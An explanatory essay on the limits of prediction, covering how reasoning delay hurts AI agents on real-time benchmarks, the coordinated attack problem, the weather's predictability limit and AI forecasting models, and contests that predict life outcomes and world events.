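An agent adds to its own delay when it stops to think. Suppose thinking longer makes the agent's choice more likely to suit the situation it started from, but any change in that situation while it thinks makes the choice wrong.

| Thinking time | Right for the original situation | Right on arrival, if 1% of situations change each second | Right on arrival, if 10% change | Right on arrival, if 50% change |
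|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 second | 80% | 79% | 72% | 40% |
| 3 seconds | 95% | 92% | 69% | 12% |
| 5 seconds | 99% | 94% | 58% | 3% |

The best thinking time is five seconds in the slowest of these worlds and one second in the next slowest. In the fastest, the agent should act at once, although half of its choices will be wrong. A faster computer would help in all three because the same thinking would take less time, but adding more steps of reasoning on the same computer might not help.

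Language models that reason at length before they answer show this effect. In *Gaia2*, a test that runs in a simulated smartphone, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) let time pass while the models were thinking. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5 from minimal to high, its overall score rose from 18% to 42%, but its score on tasks with deadlines fell from 5% to zero. When they stopped counting thinking time, the high-effort version completed 34% of the same tasks.

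Delay still hurts newer models. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 games and web tasks, such as bidding in a live auction. The best model succeeded 44% of the time. The paper also tested six of the models with the environment paused while they thought. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks with these pauses and 14% without them. More reasoning helped all six models when the environment was paused. Without pauses, it halved the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, from 16% to 8%, though it slightly helped one other model.

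Slow servers account for some of these losses. To remove this effect, Tang and colleagues also counted the same amount of time per token for every model (tokens are the small units of text a model produces). Claude's high-effort score was then 30%, still far below 70%. One model failed at a board game with a ten-second limit per move because it kept rechecking coordinates for 12.5 seconds, even though it had noted the limit. People, who acted about once every 0.9 seconds, won 72% of the games, compared with 32% for the best model. On the web tasks, which involved detailed and unfamiliar rules, people scored only 7% and the best model 52%.

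The cost of a late answer depends on how often the right answer changes. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, study programs that keep applying their latest decision until a new one arrives, such as one that pauses a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. If the right decision changes K times in T seconds and the program always decides correctly but L seconds late, it is right for a share of the time equal to about

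1 − KL/T

If a situation changes 20 times in two minutes and an agent takes three seconds to respond to each change, its response is up to date only half the time. In one test, OpenAI's Astra made the right decision in 1,438 of 1,440 cases when time didn't count, but scored only 49.5% when it did. A model called Jev, which answers in about a quarter of a second, made the right decision in only 62% of cases but scored 58.5% when time counted.

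Combining a fast model with a slow one can help. The best system that Lin and Wang tested used Astra to correct a faster model and scored 69.5%. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a fast model choose moves in simple games while it read a slower model's unfinished reasoning. As time pressure rose, the pair's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the slow model's score when playing alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05. In one game, the slow model on its own steered a snake into a wall by following a plan made for the snake's earlier position.

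Training can also teach a model when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in three ways to play a game in which a frog crosses a busy road. The table shows the results at the highest time pressure, on a version of the game the model had not practised.

| Training | Won | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a bad move |
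|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for each move | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking per move | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| The game keeps moving, and speeds up during training | 69% | 19% | 12% |

The model in the last row also received new observations while it was still thinking, so it could drop an outdated plan. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in two simple games, and their method requires control over the speed of the world during training, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world.

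### Agreement over an unreliable line

When two agents must act together, a delay or a lost message creates a problem that neither can solve by reasoning alone. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will lose his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither will attack without hearing from the other.

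No set of rules can lead the generals to attack and also guarantee that neither attacks alone. Suppose such rules exist, and consider the joint attack that follows the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have been delivered, because the generals have ruled out a joint attack without any. Now suppose the enemy instead captures the messenger carrying the last of those messages, and any who set out later. The general who sent it still attacks, because nothing more was going to reach him anyway and so he can't tell the difference. The other general must attack too, because the rules guarantee that neither attacks alone. But this joint attack follows one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the first followed the fewest.

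In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) explained the result in terms of what the generals know. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. They proved that if the rules prevent either general from attacking alone, then whenever the generals attack, the attack must be common knowledge. Each message adds only one layer of knowledge. When the plan arrives, the second general knows it, but the first doesn't know that it arrived. The first learns this from a reply, but then the second doesn't know whether the reply arrived.

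*Common knowledge revisited* describes a result that if messages may fail to arrive, communication can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without it. The same is true if messages always arrive but may take any length of time. A guaranteed limit on delivery time therefore helps more than fast delivery. If both generals know that every messenger arrives within a day, and their clocks agree, a single message sent two days before the attack is enough to coordinate it.

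In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that even a very reliable line may not help two players act together if they insist on confirmation. In his example, their computers automatically confirm each other's messages until one fails to arrive, and each message has a 1% chance of failing. A player whose latest message has had no reply can't tell whether that message failed, which has a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely. If the other player would not act without that message, acting has less than an even chance of success, so a player who would lose more by acting alone than gain by acting together should not act. The first player won't act if no message got through, so the same argument applies after one message, then two, and so on. Neither player ever acts, however many confirmations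 they have exchanged. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way.

The generals can almost always coordinate if they give up certainty. Suppose the first sends five messengers with the same order, each with a 10% chance of capture, and attacks without waiting for a reply. The second attacks if at least one messenger arrives. The first general will then attack alone only once in 100,000 times. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet described the condition in general terms, which is that each side must believe with high probability that the plan holds, that the other side believes this with high probability, and so on.

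Many tasks don't require simultaneous action. Two banks that must both record a payment can do so at different times. The first bank's computer keeps resending the record until a confirmation arrives, and each copy carries the same number so that the second bank doesn't enter the payment twice. As long as messages sometimes get through, both banks will eventually have the payment on their books, although this never becomes common knowledge between them.

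## How far ahead can the weather be predicted?

Prediction can make up for old information only while errors stay small, and in the atmosphere they grow. Forecasters run a model of the atmosphere forward from their best estimate of its present state, called the analysis. They update the analysis with new observations, as an agent in a POMDP updates its belief, but some error always remains in it. Meteorologists have argued since the 1960s about whether smaller errors would keep extending forecasts, or whether there is an intrinsic limit that would remain even with a perfect model and almost perfect measurements.

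### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules but tiny differences between two starting states grow until the states are unrelated. Even the simple rule x → 4x(1 − x) is chaotic. The table shows the results of applying it repeatedly to two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.022 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.043 |
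| Second value | 0.301 | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.258 | 0.719 | 0.620 |

As long as the difference is small, it doubles at each step on average, so someone who measures the starting value a thousand times more precisely can predict about ten more steps.

Suppose forecast errors double every D days, and a forecast becomes useless when its error has grown from e to E. The forecast then lasts

D × log₂(E/e) days

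If forecast errors double every two days, cutting the initial error tenfold extends the forecast by about 6.6 days, because the error takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings to reach the same size. Another tenfold cut adds another 6.6 days. In ordinary chaos, the measurement accuracy a forecast requires grows exponentially with its length, but better measurement always extends it.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) reported in *Climatic Predictability* that errors generally doubled in two to four days in the large models of the time. Selz and Craig (2026) report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that errors as large as those in current forecasts double in about a day. At that rate, reducing the initial error tenfold would extend the forecast by only about 3.3 days.

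### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, two almost identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time. He wrote in his abstract, quoted in Physics Today, that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

His argument starts from the fact that small features of the weather change faster than large ones. A single cloud can form and vanish within an hour, while a storm system lasts for days. Errors in small features spoil the forecast of features twice as large, and the errors there then spoil the forecast of still larger ones. Suppose errors in features 500 kilometres across take six days to spoil the forecast of features 1,000 kilometres across, and this time halves each time the sizes are halved.

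| Smallest features observed correctly | Length of a useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 6 days |
| 500 km | 6 + 3 = 9 days |
| 250 km | 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 10.5 days |
| 125 km | 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 11.25 days |
| Arbitrarily small | 12 days |

If the largest step takes time T, the total is T + T/2 + T/4 + …, which never exceeds 2T. Lutsko (2019), in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?*, makes the same point about a forecasting system accurate down to 10 kilometres. Refining it to 5 kilometres would extend the forecast only a little, and refining it to 2.5 would extend it even less.

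The limit exists only if the steps shrink fast enough. If the top step takes time T and each step below it takes a fraction r of the time of the one above, the total is T/(1 − r). *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) explains that Lorenz took the time for each step to be proportional to the turnover time of an eddy of that size. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by about 0.63, so the total is about 2.7T. In a flat, two-dimensional flow, small eddies take as long to turn over as large ones, so the sum grows without end and there is no limit.

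The atmosphere's winds follow the two-dimensional pattern at large scales and change to the three-dimensional one at scales of a few hundred kilometres. On Lorenz's theory, better measurements should therefore let forecasts reach much further ahead at first, but further improvements should eventually stop helping.

According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main criticism of Lorenz's model is that it used equations for two-dimensional flow while he emphasised results for a distribution of energy that belongs to three-dimensional turbulence. The model also left out friction and the way temperature differences between the tropics and the poles feed storms. These gaps cast more doubt on the length of the limit than on its existence, since the shrinking series depends only on small eddies turning over faster than large ones and passing on their errors.

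### Where the two weeks came from

The limit of about two weeks came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Lorenz with it. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, Charney's group extrapolated it from the five-day doubling time of errors in the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early computer model of the global atmosphere.

An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. This is ordinary chaos, in which how far ahead the weather can be predicted depends on the size of the initial error. The original two-week figure therefore didn't rest on Lorenz's shrinking series, and by itself it gave no reason to think that better measurements would stop helping. *Exploring the Origin* proposes calling the two-week limit the "Predictability Limit Hypothesis", by analogy with Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress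 in computer chips.

In 1975 Lorenz reached a similar figure by another route. He argued that errors in features too small for a model to represent reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the larger features, which then double every three days. So even with perfect observations of the large features, a forecast would be off by about 8 degrees after ten days. He concluded that day-to-day forecasts seemed to have an absolute limit of a few weeks.

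### What imperfect models and measurements cost

Researchers can separate error caused by the model from error caused by the starting state. They run one model several times from slightly different starting states and treat one run as the real weather. All the runs share the model's flaws, so they drift apart only because they started differently.

Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, did this for 12 starting dates, with starting errors as large as today's and with smaller ones. They counted a forecast as useful until its error reached half the energy of the difference between two unrelated weather patterns. That threshold corresponds to an anomaly correlation of about 0.6, which forecasters commonly treat as the lowest useful value. The anomaly correlation compares the forecast's departures from normal weather with the actual departures.

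| Forecast for the middle latitudes | Useful for |
|---|---|
| The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) | 7 days |
| Perfect model, today's starting errors | 8.5 days |
| Perfect model, almost no starting error | 13 days |

On these figures, a perfect model would extend forecasts by only a day and a half, and a nearly perfect starting state would add another four and a half days. Forecasts would reach the 13-day limit once errors in the starting state fell to about 10% of their present size. Reducing those errors further would bring almost no benefit, because errors at the smallest scales grow so fast.

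Starting states can improve without new instruments. Between 2002 and 2018, ECMWF's forecasts gained 1.1 days of skill. When the centre redid the forecasts for those years with one fixed system, the gain was only 0.3 days. That gain must have come from better observations, since nothing else changed. About three quarters of the progress therefore came from better models and better use of the data.

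The figure of 13 days depends on the model and on the definition of a useful forecast. In other experiments of this kind, errors leveled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. All these estimates also depend on errors growing in the real atmosphere as they do in the simulated one.

### Skill at 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit using GraphCast, a forecasting neural network trained on past weather. A computer can calculate how each number in GraphCast's starting state affects the forecast's error. Vonich and Hakim used this to adjust the starting state and rerun the forecast, hundreds of times, until the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible.

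They did this for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, and fitted each one to the following 14 days. The average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecasts to 32 days. Forecasts of the pattern of high and low pressure then kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill until day 33.

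The adjustments were about as large as the errors forecasters normally expect in a starting state. On average, they strengthened the circulation that carries air up near the equator and down in the subtropics. Independent measurements from weather balloons suggest that ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that supplied the original starting states, makes part of this circulation too weak. The adjustments may therefore have corrected some real errors.

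The adjustments also corrected for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average reduction in error peaked at 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same point. The comparison slightly disadvantages Pangu-Weather, which can't use all the adjusted information, but Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments partly compensate for GraphCast's errors.

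### Why a good starting state is not a forecast

Someone who knows the outcome can find a starting state that leads to it, even when nobody could have predicted it. Suppose a quantity starts at 0. Each day it doubles, and then a fair coin toss adds or subtracts 1. A model includes the doubling but not the coin tosses. After five tosses, someone picks the starting value that would have made the model's forecast correct.

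| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Actual value | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| Model started at the true value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model started with hindsight | 0.66 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 5.25 | 10.5 | 21 |

The false starting value gives far more accurate results than the true one, with an error of at most 0.66 through day five. It equals 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + 1/16 − 1/32, so it encodes the five tosses. Because the model doubles everything, a tiny change at the start can have the same effect as a shock that arrives days later. A second model that also doubled would do just as well from this start, so its success wouldn't prove that the starting value was correct. On day six the model's error is 1 whichever way the coin falls, and after that it usually grows.

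GraphCast's errors also double about once a day after they settle into steady growth, and its adjusted forecasts returned to ordinary error growth when the fitted period ended. Vonich and Hakim argue that the most natural explanation of their results is that the atmosphere's large patterns are predictable for at least 30 days and small-scale errors hardly affect them. They point out that each starting state had to reproduce a long series of weather maps, not just one. But the model with hindsight also followed the coin-toss path every day, so matching a long series doesn't rule out the other explanation, that the adjusted states encode later disturbances.

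Turning the result into a forecast would require finding the right adjustment using only observations available before the weather happened. Vonich and Hakim agree that nobody can do this yet. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state requires no knowledge of the weather that followed once the average is known, but it reduced errors by only 1–2%. Reusing an adjustment from an earlier date also looks unpromising, because finding one took 14 days of later weather, and the adjustments for temperature, wind and pressure patterns lose most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two.

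A more promising approach is to choose the state of the atmosphere several days ago that best fits all the observations since, then run a forecast model forward from there through today. Forecasters already do something similar, but Craig and Selz estimate that a forecast typically uses only four to five days of observations. A longer period might give a better estimate of the present state, but it couldn't reveal disturbances that haven't happened yet.

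### Do AI models contain the butterfly effect?

Lorenz's limit depends on what happens to extremely small errors, and Selz and Craig tested whether AI models reproduce it. They gave six models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty. For comparison, they used ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics.

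In ICON the differences grew very rapidly wherever there were storms and heavy rain. At the finest resolution, their energy rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The differences then spread outwards from the storms and began to grow more slowly in the larger weather systems. Selz and Craig ran coarser versions of ICON for 45 days with ten sizes of starting error. As the starting error shrank, the length of a useful forecast levelled off at about 12 to 13 days.

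None of the AI models reproduced this process. Pangu-Weather and another model, Aurora, showed no fast early error growth and no limit, so every cut in the starting error extended the forecast. GraphCast showed a limit of about 15 days, but its early error growth came from rounding errors and other numerical noise spread evenly over the globe, not from storms. Two models showed fast error growth when run on graphics processors but none when run on ordinary processors.

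Selz and Craig think the training data are the likely cause. The models learned from reconstructions of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test. Training also rewarded most of them for predicting the average of the plausible outcomes. A model trained this way should give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical starting states, because its training data can't show which was right.

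This weakens the argument from GraphCast, since a model without realistic small-scale error growth may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim reply that leaving out this growth may be correct if small errors have little effect at large scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some support. In simulations of two winter storms, the starting errors were largest at the largest scales, which suggests that these large-scale errors often limit forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. But that finding applies to errors as large as today's, and Lorenz's limit would apply only after forecasters had removed most of them.

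ICON's behaviour isn't a direct observation of the atmosphere either. Selz and Craig used a single starting date and could run only three days at the resolution that represents storms explicitly. Their results are still the better guide to how tiny errors grow, because ICON calculates the air's motion from physical laws, while the AI models had no examples of such growth to learn from. Missing this growth makes little difference to everyday AI forecasts, because their starting errors are so large.

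### A ceiling of 129 days

Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth avoid the question of how tiny errors grow. Toth objects in Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* that nobody can observe such errors, so earlier studies had to make somewhat arbitrary assumptions about them.

Zhang and Toth put the upper limit on weather prediction at 129 days, give or take 7. They reason that an atmosphere isolated from the rest of the universe could be forecast forever if it followed fixed laws and its state were known exactly. But the real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, whose fine details are random at the quantum level. This adds noise at the smallest scales, which gradually spreads to larger ones. By the time incoming energy has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere, none of the original information remains. Zhang and Toth estimated the limit from measurements of the atmosphere's energy and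 the radiation entering and leaving it.

The two theories disagree about how quickly noise at the smallest scales reaches the largest. If Lorenz was right, the randomness in today's sunlight will spoil forecasts within a few weeks, long before the atmosphere has replaced its energy. The 129-day figure, which Toth concedes "has a theoretical feel to it", is therefore an upper bound, and the actual limit could be much shorter.

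### Forecasting the third and fourth weeks

A method that made news in October 2026 forecasts the weather more than two weeks ahead, but it predicts weekly averages, which is easier than predicting the weather on a given day. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) presents forecasts of average temperature, rainfall and air pressure for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each place, they give the probability that the week will fall into each of five ranges, from lowest to highest, each of which has occurred equally often in the past.

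The method corrects the output of existing models. One part learns from a model's past mistakes at each place and time of year, and another blends the forecast with recent weather and long-term averages. The method then averages the two results. Guan and colleagues retrain it every day using only data that would have been available on that day, so it doesn't benefit from hindsight.

They measure skill by how much a forecast improves on giving each range its historical 20% chance. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. In a live ECMWF competition in autumn 2025, their system came first for all three quantities in both weeks, ahead of 34 teams and the corrected forecasts of six national and international centres. Its rainfall scores were 0.06 to 0.07, while all six centres scored below zero.

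Those numbers are small. If a forecaster replaced the five equal chances with 12%, 15%, 19%, 22% and 32%, and these turned out to be the true frequencies, the score would be about 0.07. A forecast like that wouldn't help someone plan a wedding, but it could be worth a lot to a power company that makes hundreds of decisions that depend on the weather. The system also warned in November 2025 of a severe cold spell that hit the eastern United States in mid-December, which ECMWF's corrected forecast missed, but one success is weak evidence.

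*Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (Winn, 2026) reports that the researchers' forecasts are the first to beat historical averages between two and six weeks ahead. But the published tests cover only the third and fourth weeks, and ECMWF's corrected forecasts already beat the averages for temperature and pressure in those weeks. Cohen tells Winn that belief in a two-week limit may have discouraged people from exploring longer forecasts. A small gain in predicting weekly averages doesn't contradict Lorenz, though, because his limit concerns the detailed sequence of daily weather.

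### Why climate can be predictable when weather is not

The rule x → 4x(1 − x) gives a long-run average of 0.5 from almost any starting value. Two sequences can differ completely at step 10 and still have the same average over 10,000 steps. The climate is a set of such long-run statistics. Errors in the starting state change the day a storm arrives but have little effect on the number of storms in a typical decade.

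Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is predicting what will happen in a particular period, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. This is possible if something that changes slowly affects the weather. The usual example is sea surface temperature, which can stay above or below normal for months. A forecaster can use it to predict the average weather over the period without knowing the weather on any particular day.

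A warm sea can make a season's average temperature easier to forecast than a single day's, because averaging removes much of the daily variation but none of the sea's effect. Suppose daily temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a warm sea raises that average by 1 degree. The chance that a given day will be warmer than normal rises from 50% to 58%. Neighbouring days tend to have similar temperatures, so averaging over a 90-day season may reduce the variation only as much as averaging 13 independent days. The seasonal average then has a standard deviation of 5/√13, or 1.4 degrees, and the chance of a warmer season is 76%.

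The second kind concerns how the statistics would change if conditions changed, for example if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Researchers can run a model with the present amount and with twice as much, and compare the long-term averages. They don't need an accurate starting state, because they aren't trying to predict the order in which the weather occurs.

Climate predictions have their own sources of error. Lorenz warned that simplified descriptions of the atmosphere may fit today's climate well but fail in a very different one, and better measurements of today's weather would not fix that. He also noted that the climate might stay in one of several states for long periods without any outside cause, which would make a long average from one model run misleading. Predicting the climate of a given year also requires predicting how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so calculating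 the effect of doubled carbon dioxide is not enough.

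## How predictable are people's lives and world events?

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable by running a model of the atmosphere many times. Nobody has a comparable model of a person or a society, so social scientists hold contests in which many teams predict the same outcomes from the same data. The best score gives a rough idea of how predictable those outcomes are from that data.

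### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, used a study that has followed thousands of families in large US cities since the birth of a child around 2000. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in 2020. The 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables on about 4,000 families, covering the years from birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

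The organisers scored predictions by R², the share of the squared error that a prediction removes compared with guessing the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The best score for grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only 10% smaller than when guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9. The best models did only slightly better than a regression with four variables: the mother's education, marital status and race, and an earlier measure related to the outcome.

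It is harder to say which of the six outcomes was most predictable. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)* points out that R² is hard to compare across outcomes that aren't equally common. Eviction, for example, affected 6% of families, while layoffs affected 21%.

### Where the errors came from

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The main interviewer didn't know the children's actual or predicted grades. The table gives three cases under invented names, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4.

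| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the model lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term at an online school in the basement, often playing video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and relatives supported her while her mother was in difficulty |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the lowest answer on the survey was "not very close" |

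Lundberg and colleagues separate irreducible error, here the variation among children with identical survey answers, from learning error, which a better model could remove. All three cases illustrate irreducible error. No survey at age nine could have captured Charles's basement term, but the researchers could have asked about Lola's relatives or offered Hennessey a stronger answer option. However, the interviews didn't reveal a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

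Learning error is large because the models were trained on so few children. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children. Adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because the model has more to learn from the same number of families.

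The interviews can't show how large each part is. Their explanations also come after the fact, and most families could probably find a reason for any grade. For example, one girl's grades fell after her father died, but knowing about the death would improve predictions only if children who lose a parent usually do worse at school.

### Do national registers make lives more predictable?

Government registers cover far more people than surveys do. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used Danish records of health, work, income and residence for about 6 million people. Its model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. The researchers used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years.

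The correlation between predicted and actual deaths, adjusted for people whose fate was unknown, was 0.41, which was 11% better than the rival methods. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that detailed data make accurate individual predictions possible, in contrast to the Fragile Families result. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation (0.41² = 0.17). That is similar to the 19% for grades, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

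A Dutch contest called PreFer tested registers and a survey on the same question, which was who among residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report the results. They scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) with recall (the share of actual parents the model found):

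F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
| F1 using age, family situation and education | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 using only people's stated plans to have children | not available | 0.64 |
| Best F1 in the contest | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

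The best scores are three times the simple demographic model's, but that model is a weak baseline. It predicted a birth only when the probability exceeded 50%, while several teams tuned their cut-off to raise F1. About 15% of people in the registers had a child, so a program that predicted a birth for everyone would have had an F1 of 0.26, above the demographic model's 0.19.

People's stated plans, taken from a question put to about a thousand people, are a much better standard, and only 38% of the survey entries beat them. The survey's advantage over the registers comes partly from a higher birth rate among its respondents. When Sivak and colleagues matched the rates, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still slightly above the registers' 0.59. The survey model also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people.

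More data and newer methods helped little. The register model barely improved when trained on data from more than 100,000 people. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, just below the winner, an older method that combines many decision trees. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. But *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on data from about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks, so the PreFer result may not hold for every outcome.

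To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and plans were fully known. The only things left to chance were how long they took to conceive, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. The range in the table depends on whether failed contraception accounts for 1% or 17% of births. Better biological data might make some of this chance predictable, which would raise the ceiling. But real people, unlike the simulated ones, change their minds about having children, so the true ceiling may be lower. Better models may therefore be unable to close the whole gap between 0.76 and the estimated ceiling.

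### Eight versions of the same market

History can't be rerun like a simulation, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same market eight times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

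The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Its share of downloads varied more between these worlds than between groups of visitors who chose independently. The variation grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity. Judged by the independent visitors' choices, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After 1,000 more downloads, every split is equally likely, so 950 to 50 is as likely as 500 to 500. If visitors ignored the counts, each song would almost always get between 450 and 550. Early accidents don't average out, because they influence every later visitor.

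Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the visitors could not remove this unpredictability. That holds for anything a record company could realistically know before a release. But someone who knew each visitor's exact tastes and order of arrival might be able to predict the winner.

### How far will a post spread?

Social media offer a similar market with far more data. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times users would share each of 852 million Twitter posts containing links, using only information available before each post appeared.

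The content of a post was almost useless for predicting how much it would be shared, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of almost 0.2. Adding the user's past average number of shares raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of posts with complete data. That average alone did almost as well as all the variables together.

Martin and colleagues suspected that much of the rest was chance, so they simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users. They ran each post 1,000 times, keeping its starting user and contagiousness (the average number of new people each sharer reaches) the same. If all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R² of about 0.93. If contagiousness varied by just 15% between posts, the limit fell to 0.60, probably because the most contagious posts have the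 most variable results. Small errors in estimating contagiousness also lowered the limit.

The limits show that complete knowledge of a post and its author need not make its success predictable. Their exact values depend on a highly simplified network, so they don't prove that 0.48 is close to the best possible on Twitter. Forecasters do much better if they wait and count the first shares, because these reflect some of the chance events that have already happened.

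### Can AI forecast world events as well as people?

Since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Both teams give probabilities for outcomes in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' record.

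| Tournament | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93% of the time. The teams may still be unequal. In the spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been a few points better. Four of the professionals beat every bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots match the professionals.

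The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but the human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, although it concedes that the sample is small.

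### Are the forecasters near a ceiling?

The two teams may have reached the same level because both already extract nearly all the useful information available, or they may have matched by coincidence and could still improve a lot.

If both teams had the same information and used it perfectly, they would give the same probability on every question and get the same score. But the width of the spring interval implies that their scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question, even though the average difference was close to zero. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, although many of the bots' wins were larger. So at least one team lacked information that the other had or used its own information poorly, and the strict version of the ceiling theory is false.

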